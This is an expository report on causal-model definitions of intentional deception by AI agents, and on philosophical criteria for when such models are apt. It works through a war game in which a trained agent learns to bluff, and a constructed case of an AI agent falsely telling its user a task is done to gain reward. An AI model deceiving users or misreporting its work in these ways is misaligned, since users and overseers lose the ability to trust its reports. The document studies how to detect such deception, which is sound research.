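# When apt causal models disagree about whether an AI intended to deceive

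## How does a causal model decide whether an AI intended a false belief?

In the sense AI safety researchers have adopted from philosophy, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. A system does not deceive if it gives a wrong answer because it is mistaken, or if it misleads by accident. This distinction matters outside philosophy too. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), the European Union's AI Act prohibits marketing and deploying systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Yet researchers often leave the word undefined. In an earlier review led by Starace of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% contained no formal definition.

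One line of work defines intention mathematically, using causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with their possible values, together with equations that fix how each variable depends on others. With a model of an episode, one can calculate whether an AI intended the false belief it caused. But somebody has to choose the model. Philosophers of causation have proposed criteria for when a model is apt, meaning fit to represent a situation, but several models of one episode can meet all the criteria and still lead to opposite conclusions about intention. How much this should worry anyone who tests AI systems depends on how the calculation works.

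The case for including intention in the definition of deception rests on examples like one in Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), in which a program flips two coins. One coin determines whether the program says it will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the output reads like a plan to trade and keep quiet. Nothing in the program selects the silence for its effect on the user, so Shkolnikov reserves the word "deceit" for misrepresentation with an intent to mislead.

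Other researchers define deception by its effects instead of by intention. In the survey *AI Deception* (2025), deception occurs when a signal systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This makes detection easier, because nobody has to establish what the system was after, and the survey offers the definition as a complement to intentional ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues, by contrast, that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead anyone, so the worry about scheming AI already concerns beliefs and intentions. The same paper concedes that these can be much harder to attribute to a language model than to a person or an animal, since the model's apparent beliefs shift with the context and it readily takes a description of a situation as a role to play. The causal definitions are an attempt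 to keep intention while assuming as little as possible about a machine's inner life.

### Variables, equations and interventions

Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, introduces causal models with a girl, Suzy, who throws a rock at a window. The variable ST has the value 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not. The variable WB has the value 1 if the window breaks and 0 if it stays whole. Two equations complete the model:

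- ST = 1
- WB = ST

The equation for WB has a direction, unlike an equation in algebra. The window's state depends on the throw, not the other way around.

An intervention shows what would have happened otherwise by replacing the equation for one variable with a chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. Changing ST from 1 to 0 makes WB 0, so the window would have stayed whole if Suzy had not thrown. An intervention on WB leaves ST at 1, because changes travel only in the direction of the equations. Causal models are mainly used to get answers of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that the truth or probability of claims about what would have happened follows from a model, as do the effects of interventions.

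Suzy's throw is a "but for" cause of the breakage because both events happened and the window would not have broken without the throw. Courts use the same test, but it fails in a well-known kind of case. Suppose Billy stands by with a rock and will throw it if and only if Suzy does not throw hers. The model gains a variable BT for Billy's throw, with the equation BT = not-ST, and the window's equation becomes WB = ST or BT. If ST is set to 0, Billy throws and the window breaks anyway. The breakage no longer depends on Suzy's throw, even though her rock broke the window.

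Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting the analyst hold other variables fixed while changing the suspected cause. If BT is held at its actual value of 0 and ST is then set to 0, the window doesn't break. An event that passes this more permissive test is an actual cause. Hitchcock acknowledges that no definition in this family matches every intuition, and that what counts as a cause under each definition depends on the model.

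### Putting an agent into the model

Suzy's model doesn't represent what she wanted. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses models with two further kinds of variable. A decision variable represents what the agent does and has no equation at first. Utility variables take numerical values, and the agent's task is to maximize their expected total. In one example, a recommender system decides whether to show a user political or apolitical posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together affect the number of clicks, which is the system's utility.

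The agent supplies the missing equation through its policy, a rule that takes whatever the agent observes and returns an action. Adding the policy gives an ordinary causal model, and interventions work on it exactly as they did on Suzy's. Chance enters through background variables whose causes the model leaves out. A setting assigns a value to every background variable, and a setting and a policy together determine the value of every other variable. Deception needs at least two agents, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends the framework to several, each with its own decisions and utilities.

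### The three conditions for deception

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from the philosophers' definition and translate it into this framework. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

1. S intends to bring about T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false,
3. S does not believe φ.

In this account, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ to be true and would have acted differently had it known φ to be false. To check this, the analyst adds an observation of whether φ is true to the model and compares what the agent would do with that observation to what it does without it. Philosophers would call this acceptance, which is closely related to belief. The three researchers chose this behavioural definition to avoid any claim about what goes on inside the system, but they acknowledge that an agent's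 behaviour may not be enough to determine its beliefs or intentions.

The main example is a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, T sees this, and then T attacks or holds back. T does well by attacking a weak S or holding back against a strong one. S gains 2 if T holds back, whatever S's type, and 1 for taking the action that suits its type, defending if strong and retreating if weak.

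The game has an equilibrium in which S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so T learns nothing about S's type from seeing it defend. The odds are nine to one that S is strong, so T does better by not attacking. Let φ be "S is strong". If T could see S's type, it would attack only if S was weak. T never attacks in this equilibrium, so it acts as though it knew φ, and it would have acted differently had it known φ was false. T therefore believes that S is strong, and this belief is false when S is weak.

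S observes its own type and defends regardless. Its behaviour does not respond to φ, so by the behavioural test it does not believe φ, even when it is strong and has just observed its strength. This odd result causes no problem in the war game, where a strong S leaves T with a true belief, so there is no deception, but it shows how thin this notion of belief is.

The remaining conditions exclude innocent cases. A submarine that honestly reports the position of a minefield over a noisy channel may leave its partner with a false belief. It intended to influence the partner's course, but it did not intend the error. A tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate will occasionally call a ball in when it was out, and will intend the player to accept the call. This is not deception, because the umpire also believes the call.

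In the definition, the intention is about T's decision. The war game has no separate variable for T's belief, so the analyst infers it from T's behaviour. Intending the false belief therefore means intending the behaviour that shows it.

### What it takes to intend an outcome

All the definitions in this literature rest on the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it made its choice in order to secure that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money were coming to him anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

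Burning the garage has to be compared with some alternative, and the choice of alternative can change the answer. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) makes the comparison explicit with a reference set, the alternatives against which the analyst weighs the agent's actual choice. In one example, a man has two job offers. Either job pays $1,000, which he values at 5, and requires effort, which he values at −1. The job he takes also impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 3 to him; the other would please his parents, which is worth 2. His choice is therefore worth 5 + 3 − 1 = 7.

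Suppose the alternative is taking no job, which is worth 0. If he were guaranteed the money, taking no job would be worth 5, and if he were guaranteed his girlfriend's admiration, it would be worth 3. Both are less than the 7 his chosen job is worth. If he were guaranteed both, taking no job would be worth 8, so he intended both. Now suppose the alternative is the other job, which is worth 5 + 2 − 1 = 6. If he were guaranteed the admiration alone, that job would be worth 9, which is more than 7. Guaranteeing the money changes nothing, since the other job already pays it. Compared with this alternative, he intended only to impress his girlfriend.

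Ward, Toni and Belardinelli adapted this account in 2023, including its rule that an agent intending to influence a variable intends it to take its best possible value. The rule fails when chance can produce a better value than the agent can. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues imagine a recommender system whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which produces the highest watch time. Under the older rule, the system intends the user to "watch" while asleep, an outcome it cannot influence, and does not intend the watching its recommendations cause. Their 2024 definition avoids this by attaching intention to an outcome in a particular setting.

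In words: an agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if securing that outcome there is part of its reason for choosing π over an alternative. More exactly, the outcome must belong to a minimal set, a set of outcomes whose guarantee would make some policy π′ from the reference set at least as good as π, and of which no smaller part would do. Write EU for the agent's expected utility, **Y** for the variables in the set and W for the settings in which the guarantee applies. The central condition is then

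EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with **Y** held in W at the values it has under π)

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy, π. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative policy if the analyst intervened so that, in the chosen settings, the variables in **Y** took the values they would have had under π. If the right side is at least as large, those outcomes explain the agent's choice of π, because the agent would lose nothing by switching if they were guaranteed.

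Both **Y** and W must be minimal. Otherwise Bob would count as intending the loss of the car, since "insurance money and wrecked car" also satisfies the inequality. Minimality excludes the wrecked car because the insurance money satisfies the inequality without it. An outcome does not have to be a sufficient reason by itself. Neither the salary nor the girlfriend's admiration was enough alone to make idleness attractive, but the two together were, so the man intended both.

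The causal model in this definition represents the world as the agent believes it to be. Suppose a man loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, not knowing that the victim is the uncle he was driving off to murder. He has not intentionally killed his uncle. Nobody can read a language model's causal model directly from its internals, so the 2024 paper adds a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the agent acts differently when someone guarantees the outcome in advance. The paper applies this test to GPT-4 and proves that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every intervention and switches policy only for a strict gain.

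### Why intending an outcome implies causing it

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. The short proof shows the purpose of the minimality condition.

Suppose that the agent intentionally causes an outcome in setting e. Then e is one of the settings in W where the guarantee applies. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in e, the guarantee would hold a variable at a value it was going to have anyway. Removing e from W would then leave the right side of the inequality unchanged, so W would not have been minimal. The alternative must therefore lead to a different outcome in e. This means the outcome would not have occurred but for the agent's decision, and a "but for" cause is always an actual cause.

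It follows that no agent intentionally causes something that it believes would happen whatever it did. If Suzy knows for certain that Billy will throw if she does not, she does not intentionally cause the window to break, even though her rock breaks it. She believes the window would break either way, so her reason for throwing must lie elsewhere, perhaps in wanting to be the one who breaks it. The converse does not hold, since Bob caused the loss of Alice's car without intending it.

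Theorem 7 establishes causation only in the agent's own causal model. That model may be mistaken, so the theorem does not establish that the agent's decision caused anything in the world.

### The war game worked through

The 2024 definition covers a single decision, but the war game has two. Holding T's policy fixed at "attack only if S retreats" solves this by turning T's decision into an ordinary variable with its own equation. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) fix T's policy this way in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. They also name the alternative policy for S, which is the honest policy of defending if strong and retreating if weak.

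A strong S that defends gets 2 for peace and 1 for its preferred action. A weak S that defends gets only the 2 for peace. A weak S that honestly retreats gets 1 for its preferred action but is attacked.

| S's policy | S is strong (0.9) | S is weak (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with "no attack" guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

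Always defending gives S an expected payoff of 2.9, while honesty gives 2.8, so S always defends. If T is guaranteed to hold back, as it does when S always defends, a weak S can retreat safely and get 2 + 1 = 3. The expected payoff of honesty then rises to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0. Since 2.9 ≤ 3.0, the inequality holds with "no attack" as the only guaranteed outcome. Without that guarantee, honesty yields only 2.8 and the inequality fails. "No attack" is therefore a minimal set by itself, and S intended it.

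The result also depends on the settings in which "no attack" is guaranteed. If it is guaranteed only when S is weak, honesty still yields 3.0, because an honest S that is strong defends and is not attacked anyway. If it is guaranteed only when S is strong, honesty stays at 2.8. The minimal set of settings therefore contains only the one in which S is weak, and S intentionally causes T to hold back only in that setting. Theorem 7 holds here, because a weak S that had retreated would have been attacked, while for a strong S the two policies are the same. Since the conditions on belief are already met, S deceives T about its strength exactly when it is weak, which is one time in ten.

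Sahbane and colleagues also trained agents on this game. Without any intervention, the agent playing S learned the dishonest policy of always defending. When they cut the link from S's decision to T's during training, so that S could gain nothing by influencing T, S learned the honest policy. This is what we would expect if S had learned the dishonest policy because it influenced T, though the result was easy to predict in a game this small.

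Every step of the calculation used the analyst's inputs, including the choice of the honest policy as the alternative. If the only alternative had been to always retreat, a guarantee of "no attack" would have raised that policy's value from 0.1 to 2.1, still below 2.9, and the wish to avoid an attack would not have explained S's choice by itself. The algorithm that Sahbane and colleagues use to check for deception therefore requires the user to supply the reference policy.

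Whether S intended "no attack" also depends on the modeler's choice of variables. If the model leaves out T's decision and S's utility depends directly on its own type and action, the payoffs are still 2.9 and 2.8, but the model no longer contains a "no attack" outcome for S to intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same sensitivity in a trolley problem where someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, and the body of a man standing there stops it before it reaches five others. If the collision and the man's death are separate variables, and the collision stops the trolley, the person who diverted it intended to hit the man but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, that person intended his death, even though their preferences and action are the same.

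## What must a causal model satisfy to count as apt?

In the trolley problem, merging two variables into one changed the verdict on whether the person at the switch intended a death. If every choice of variables were acceptable, a modeler could reach almost any verdict about intention, so it matters which models count as apt. Philosophers have developed criteria for aptness mainly to judge what caused what in a particular episode, and those criteria may not work for intention.

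McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* surveys the criteria for an apt causal model. A model is apt only under an interpretation, which gives each value of each variable a meaning, and only for a particular situation and purpose. The survey finds universal agreement on four requirements. The model must be accurate, each variable's values must be exclusive and exhaustive, and different variables must stand for distinct things. Philosophers still dispute every further principle for choosing variables.

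### The agreed requirements

A model is accurate if the relations in its equations really hold and its starting values match what happened. Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give an example of a plausible model that fails this test. A careless camper plans a trip for the first weekend in June and will go unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, he will leave his campfire unattended and start a forest fire. Suppose the model has one variable for the trip and one for the fire, with the values "none", "May" and "June". The camper stays at home only if the fire variable is "May", so an intervention that sets it to "June" sends him camping. According to this model, starting a fire in June would make him leave at the beginning of June, which gets the causal order backwards. Separate variables for a fire in May and a fire in June solve the problem,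 because only an intervention on the May variable then changes his plans.

Accuracy also requires interventions to have a definite meaning. A post on the forum LessWrong, *but where do the variables of my causal model come from*, illustrates this with total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. Different ways of reaching the same total have different effects on heart disease, so no equation can describe the effect of setting the total alone. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) identifies a more general ambiguity, which is that a model specifies what follows from setting a variable to 5 but not which real-world actions count as setting it. Making a user believe that a task is done is ambiguous in the same way, since one could reassure the user or finish the task.

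The values of a variable are exclusive if no two of them can hold together, and exhaustive if they cover every possibility. In another version of the rock-throwing story, Suzy and Billy both throw at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. A modeler might use one variable for whose rock hits, with 1 for Suzy's and 0 for Billy's. This breaks both requirements, because both rocks could hit the bottle or both could miss. The model also wrongly implies that Suzy's throw is not a cause, because, as Halpern and Hitchcock point out, nothing one can vary in it makes the shattering depend on her throw.

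Leaving out a value can also make it impossible to state how a situation works. Suppose a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers always obey the higher-ranking officer when orders conflict. If each officer's variable has only two values, one for ordering a march and one for giving no order, the orders never conflict and the model cannot represent the major's authority. Each variable needs a third value for some other order. It is less clear when a variable has enough values. McDonald asks whether a variable for the colour of a bell pepper must cover the whole visible spectrum or only the colours that peppers can have.

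Distinctness excludes variables with a logical, definitional or constitutive link between them. For example, Martha could not have said "hello" loudly without saying it, so a model with a variable for each makes her saying "hello" look like a cause of her saying it loudly. Such a model also permits a nonsensical intervention in which Martha doesn't say "hello" but says it loudly. The war game carries a similar risk because Ward, Toni and Belardinelli define T's belief by T's behaviour. A model with one variable for that belief and another for the decision that reveals it would link the two by definition.

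Some philosophers add independent manipulability, which requires every combination of the variables' values to be possible. Suppose Jones dies shortly before his 80th birthday. A model might have one variable for whether Jones was ever born and another for whether he dies then or lives on. If he was never born, he does neither, so the second variable has no value to take. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that we cannot use this model to show that Jones's birth caused his death. McDonald thinks independent manipulability follows from distinctness, at least if "possible" means the same thing in both. But what counts as possible is unsettled. One train cannot occupy two tracks at once, but two trains could, so whether the occupation of one track is distinct from the occupation of the other depends on what the modeler allows to vary and what stays fixed.

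### Serious possibilities and gerrymandered properties

Several philosophers hold that an apt causal model may represent only serious possibilities. Without this condition, a simple counterfactual test implies that the Queen's failure to water your plants killed them, because they would have lived if she had watered them. The condition avoids this result because her watering them is not a serious possibility. McDonald describes the condition as controversial because its supporters have to explain what makes a possibility serious. If that depends on human interests, so does actual causation, which is unacceptable to anyone who thinks causes exist independently of us. One could instead hold that actual causation depends partly on us while the underlying causal structure does not.

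Another proposal limits the properties that variables may represent. Suppose one variable represents whether you have the property of being such that Socrates died in Athens in 399 BC, and another represents whether Plato grieves for his teacher. Your having this property would then count as a cause of Plato's grief. A rule that permits only intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of anything else, would exclude this model. But it would also exclude a variable for whether Socrates's wife, Xanthippe, became a widow, which may be what made her sad. McDonald prefers a weaker rule against purely extrinsic properties, and also considers one against gerrymandered properties, which are artificially pieced together. These weaker rules fit our causal judgments better but are vaguer.

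### Does a model need a normality ordering?

A model can be accurate and still lead to the wrong verdict about causation. In a standard example, an assassin plans to poison the King's coffee but decides against it. A bodyguard has already put an antidote in the coffee, as he does every morning. The King survives, but not because of the antidote. The obvious equation is that the King survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. Now suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The equation for this case has the same form, since the window breaks if Suzy throws or Billy throws. Here each throw seems to be a cause of the breakage. But a definition of causation that relies only on the equations must treat the two cases alike, so if Billy's throw is a cause, the antidote is too.

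Halpern and Hitchcock address this with a normality ordering, a ranking of possible courses of events by how typical or proper they are. When testing for a cause, the analyst may consider only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. The King's survival depends on the antidote only if there is poison in the coffee. Since poisoning coffee is less normal than leaving it alone, the antidote doesn't count as a cause.

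They apply the same idea to a hospital with 100 doctors, none of whom treats a patient called Billy. Only one doctor was assigned to treat him. It would have been more normal for that doctor to treat Billy than for nobody to, but less normal for any of the other 99 to step in. So only the assigned doctor's failure to treat Billy is a cause of his continuing illness.

"Normal" has several meanings here, including what usually happens, what is morally right, what an institution permits and how a part is supposed to function. Halpern and Hitchcock cite an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which a university department lets administrative assistants take pens but forbids professors to. Participants were more likely to see a professor's action as a cause than an assistant's. This is evidence that people use norms when they judge causation, but it doesn't show that causation itself depends on norms.

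The ordering also gives the modeler a lot of freedom. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that one can make any claim of actual causation false by ranking the actual events as more normal than every alternative that would support it. McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* further objects that norms can conflict, and that nobody has provided a principle for weighing them against each other. It also objects that if the rules about office pens help determine what caused what, causation is no longer independent of human minds.

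Gallow (2023), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, argues that a model's equations are not enough to determine what caused what. Suppose Aunt Em sees a tornado coming and hides in the storm cellar. The tornado destroys the house, but she survives. With suitable variables, her case has the same equations as one in which a British agent supplies the poison that kills a president, and an American agent, seeing this, abandons a plan to use explosives. The British agent's action caused the death, but the tornado did not cause Aunt Em to survive.

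Gallow distinguishes the cases by marking some values as defaults and others as departures. As a rough test, a value is probably a default if it is natural to describe it as "nothing happened". This test is hard to apply to a language model that has to write a report, because something happens whether the report is honest or misleading.

### Which mediating variables can a model leave out?

McDonald solves the antidote problem without norms by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison. Neutralization requires both poison and antidote, and the King survives if there is no poison or if neutralization occurs. The antidote can now affect survival only through neutralization. Survival would depend on the antidote only if the coffee were poisoned, but then neutralization would occur, which it actually did not. The definition of causation McDonald uses does not allow such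 changes along the path from cause to effect, so the antidote is not a cause.

This solution needs a rule for which variables to add, since there are always more events between a cause and its effect. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer required a model to capture the "essential structure" of a situation, but did not explain which structure is essential. McDonald answers by distinguishing full from partial mediation.

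Suppose only Suzy throws a rock, and it breaks a window. A variable for whether the rock hits the window fully mediates between the throw and the breakage, because the throw makes no further difference once that variable is fixed. The equation for the window therefore no longer includes the throw. Neutralization only partially mediates between the poison and the King's survival. Neutralization depends on the poison, but the equation for survival still includes the poison, because without neutralization the King's survival depends on whether there is poison.

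Gallow and McDonald agree that leaving out a fully mediating variable does no harm. Gallow's *A Model-Invariant Theory of Singular Causation* applies this rule to a variable that depends directly on only one other variable and directly affects only one. A correct model remains correct without this variable, provided that the remaining equations can still produce every value of the variables they govern. Gallow's *A model-invariant theory of causation* (2021) develops a theory in which removing an inessential variable doesn't change the causal verdicts.

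Gallow's rule covers only removal, so it does not help a modeler who left out something important at the start. McDonald therefore proposes Evident Mediation, which requires a model to include any variable that would partially mediate between two variables already in it, as long as the model would remain accurate.

McDonald argues that this does not require endless additions, such as variables for whether something blocks the cue ball on its way to knocking the 8-ball into a pocket, or whether the ball explodes. If there is nothing on the table to block the ball, no blocking will occur whether or not the player strikes it, so a variable for blocking would not depend on the strike and would not mediate at all. A more serious problem is that a modeler may fail to notice a partially mediating variable. McDonald concedes that checking for this relies partly on whether the model's verdicts agree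 with our intuitions, which makes it harder to use the model to correct those intuitions.

Gallow and McDonald disagree about whether a model also needs default values. In one case that divides them, a bodyguard accidentally spills antidote into the King's coffee. The assassin is obliged to poison the King but doesn't want to kill him, so when she sees the antidote, she adds the poison, and the King survives. Many philosophers deny that the antidote caused his survival, since it protected him only from a danger that it had created. Adding a variable for whether the poison is neutralized does not give that result, but default values can. McDonald does not find it so wrong to count the antidote as a cause, and suggests that such cases may be the only reason to prefer Gallow's theory.

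### Halpern's results on stability

Stability requires that no apt conservative extension of a model reverse its verdict. A conservative extension adds variables while keeping all relations among the old ones. The motivation is that adding detail to a correct description should not overturn what we have already learned from it. According to McDonald's survey, few philosophers accept stability as a criterion in its own right, and most want it to follow from something else. Stability also matters less for theories that base a global verdict on every apt model than for those that rely on a single model's local verdict.

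Adding variables to a causal model can change its verdict. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If the model contains only the two throws and the shattering, Billy's throw counts as a cause. It no longer counts if we add variables for each rock hitting the bottle, with Billy's rock hitting only if Suzy's does not. Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that causal verdicts can alternate forever as more variables are added.

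The proof starts with two unrelated events, A and B, that both happen. A is not a cause of B. Halpern then adds a variable X, whose actual value is 1, and an equation that prevents B if A is absent and X is 0. While X stays at 1, A and B are as unrelated as before, so the extension is conservative. But the definition of actual causation lets the analyst set X to 0, which makes B depend on A, so A now counts as a cause of B.

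Next, Halpern adds a variable Y that copies X. Without A, B now fails only if X and Y are both 0, so the analyst must set both to 0 to make B depend on A. B also fails if A happens while X is 1 and Y is 0. The definition requires A to lead to B even if the analyst undoes some of these changes. Undoing the change to X while keeping Y at 0 prevents B, so A is no longer a cause. Repeating the two steps with new variables switches the verdict back and forth without end.

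In this construction, the verdict changes to "yes" only when the analyst gives an added variable a value that its own equation would not give it. Halpern shows that the verdict stops alternating if such departures are abnormal and the analyst may not use abnormal alternatives. A single event that is not a cause then remains a non-cause in every conservative extension, so adding variables can change a verdict from "yes" to "no" but not back.

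The result is slightly weaker when two events are a cause only in combination. In Halpern's example, two optical scanners record a vote. In the initial model, one scanner's reading is a cause of the candidate's victory by itself, so the pair of readings is not, because a cause may contain no unnecessary parts. Adding a variable stops the single reading from being a cause, which makes the pair a cause. Adding another stops the pair from being a cause too. The verdict on a combination can therefore go from "no" to "yes" to "no", but it cannot go from "yes" to "no" and back to "yes".

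Halpern acknowledges that the normality assumption is strong, since it treats whatever actually happened with the added variables as normal. He thinks this is often reasonable because the things people leave out of a model are usually behaving as expected, which is why nobody noticed them. Gallow's 2023 theory provides the opposite guarantee, that an event which counts as a cause will still count as one no matter which variables are added.

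### How the length of a report can change the verdict

The following example was constructed for this report. An AI agent has not finished a task and has to report to its user, who will believe the report. The agent gains 10 if the user believes the task is done. It can falsely report in one line that the task is done, or it can honestly explain what is missing, which takes more words and lowers its payoff by 2. The false report yields 10 and the honest one yields 0 − 2 = −2. The agent sends the false report, and the only alternative in the reference set is the honest one.

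Let R be 1 if the report is honest and 0 if it is false, and let B be 1 if the user believes the task is done and 0 otherwise. In the smaller model, the cost of length is part of the utility equation:

- B = 1 − R
- U = 10B − 2R

The larger model adds a variable L, which is 1 if the report is long and 0 if it is short:

- B = 1 − R
- L = R
- U = 10B − 2L

To find out what the agent intended, the analyst supposes that some outcomes of the false report would happen even if the agent reported honestly, then checks whether honesty would have a utility of at least 10. Only B and L are candidates for these outcomes, because guaranteeing the utility itself would make any alternative just as good and explain nothing.

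| Guaranteed outcome | Value of honesty in the smaller model | Value of honesty in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| User believes the task is done | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Report is short | Not in the model | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Both | Not in the model | 10 − 0 = 10 |

In the smaller model, guaranteeing the belief raises the value of honesty only to 8, which is less than 10, so the agent did not intend the belief. In the larger model, guaranteeing either outcome alone is not enough, but guaranteeing both raises the value of honesty to 10. Belief and length therefore form a minimal set, and the agent intended both, just as the man with two job offers intended both the salary and his girlfriend's admiration.

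In the smaller model, the agent did not intend the belief or anything else, because no outcome, if guaranteed, would make the honest report as good as the false one. This is hard to accept, since the false report is worth 12 points more to the agent than the honest one, and the belief accounts for 10 of those points.

Both models nevertheless meet the four agreed requirements. The only doubt is whether length is distinct from the report. It is, because R stands only for whether the report is honest. Someone could shorten an honest report or pad a false one, so every combination of values is possible. If R stood for the exact text, it would fix the length by definition, and the larger model would be inapt.

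The larger model is also a conservative extension of the smaller one, because the utility is the same in both for any values of R and B. Stability therefore excludes the smaller model, so the agent counts as having intended the false belief unless another apt extension reverses the verdict again.

The rules about mediating variables do not exclude the smaller model. Length (L) depends only on R and affects only the utility, so it fully mediates between them. Gallow's rule therefore allows a modeler to remove it from a correct model, and Evident Mediation does not require putting it back. The omission is harmless when judging causation, since both models agree that the false report caused the user's belief. But omitting such a variable can matter when judging intention, because the test for intention has the analyst guarantee outcomes one by one, and without L the analyst can no longer guarantee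 a short report.

Halpern's theorem does not help either. It prevents a verdict about a single cause from changing from "no" to "yes", but adding L changes a verdict about intention in that way. The normality assumption cannot simply be extended to intention, because it rules out alternatives in which an added variable departs from its equation. An honest but short report is such an alternative, and the analyst needs it to test whether the agent cared about length.

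In this case, only stability rules out the smaller model, and few philosophers accept stability as a criterion in its own right. Anyone who accepts just the four agreed requirements must count both models as apt, even though the agent intended the false belief in only one of them.

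## Why can two apt models still disagree?

For anyone who accepts stability, adding a variable for the length of the AI agent's report settled that dispute. We could try to settle other disagreements between two models about what an AI intended the same way, by building a model that extends both and adopting its verdict, but sometimes no apt model extends both.

### A disagreement that no larger model can settle

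The following argument is this report's own. A verdict, whether "yes" or "no", is stable if no apt conservative extension of the model reverses it. To avoid circularity, "apt" here means meeting every accepted requirement except stability.

Suppose that model M's verdict is that the agent intended the false belief, that model N's verdict is that it did not, and that both verdicts are stable. If some apt model E were a conservative extension of both, its verdict would have to be "yes" because it extends M and "no" because it extends N. E cannot give both verdicts, so M and N have no common apt conservative extension.

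So if two models disagree and somebody finds an apt extension of both, at least one of their verdicts was unstable. The converse does not hold, since models without a common extension may still agree.

Halpern's theorem about normality is too weak for this proof because it preserves only the verdict "no". E would have to keep N's "no", but M's "yes" could still change to "no", so there would be no contradiction. This happens in the two models of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Billy's throw is a cause in the simpler model but not in the more detailed one, which extends both the simpler model and, trivially, itself. Gallow's guarantee that a cause remains a cause preserves only "yes", so N's "no" could still change to "yes". Both results also concern causation rather than intention.

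*Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) gives conditions under which a policymaker can merge causal models from different experts. Roughly, two models are compatible if, for each variable they share, one model can be treated as the authority on how that variable behaves. Any conclusion about the effects of interventions that follows from either model then also follows from the merged model. This doesn't guarantee agreement about causes, since the two rock-throwing models agree about every intervention they can both represent and still disagree about Billy.

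Alrajeh and colleagues found that experts' models of real problems are often incompatible in this strict sense, so they also developed weaker notions of compatibility and a way to merge only the parts that fit together. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (2020) points out that two experts may seem to disagree only because one of them was not focusing on certain variables. Other disagreements remain no matter how many variables the modelers add.

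### One train or several?

A train approaches a fork, and an engineer flips a switch that sends it down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have if she had left the switch alone. Did flipping the switch cause the train to arrive?

McDonald argues that the answer depends on whether the number of trains may vary. This is a question about background possibilities, meaning what the modeler lets vary and what the modeler holds fixed.

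Suppose first that there could only have been one train. It cannot be on both tracks at once, so "left" and "right" must be values of a single variable, T. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) adds a third value, "neither", for a train that breaks down, because otherwise the train would arrive whatever value T had and the equation for its arrival would be empty. Let F be 1 if the engineer flips the switch and A be 1 if the train arrives:

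- T = right if F = 1, and left if F = 0
- A = 1 if T is left or right, and 0 if T is neither

Setting F to 0 sends the train left, and it still arrives. It also arrives if T is held at "right", whatever the engineer does. So flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival.

Now suppose that there could have been another train. Both tracks could then be occupied at once, so each needs its own variable. Let L be 1 if there is a train on the left track and R be 1 if there is one on the right:

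- L = 1 − F
- R = F
- A = 1 if L = 1 or R = 1

The engineer flipped the switch, so R is 1 and L is 0. If we hold L at its actual value of 0 and set F to 0, R becomes 0 too, so both tracks are empty and no train arrives. Flipping the switch is therefore a cause of the arrival in this model.

McDonald notes that this second verdict conflicts with common intuition. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl explain that a model of this kind treats the tracks as independent mechanisms, so an accident could change one without affecting the other. They do not think anyone can prove that a given model is the right one.

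The agreed requirements don't determine which of these models to use, because each model meets them only against a different set of background possibilities. If there could only have been one train, separate variables for the two tracks violate distinctness. If there could have been several trains, a single variable violates exclusivity, because "left" and "right" could both hold.

One also cannot merge the two models. A common extension would have to contain T, L and R, but the train taking the right-hand track is the same thing as there being a train on that track. An intervention that set T to "right" and R to 0 would not describe any possible situation, so the merged model would violate distinctness.

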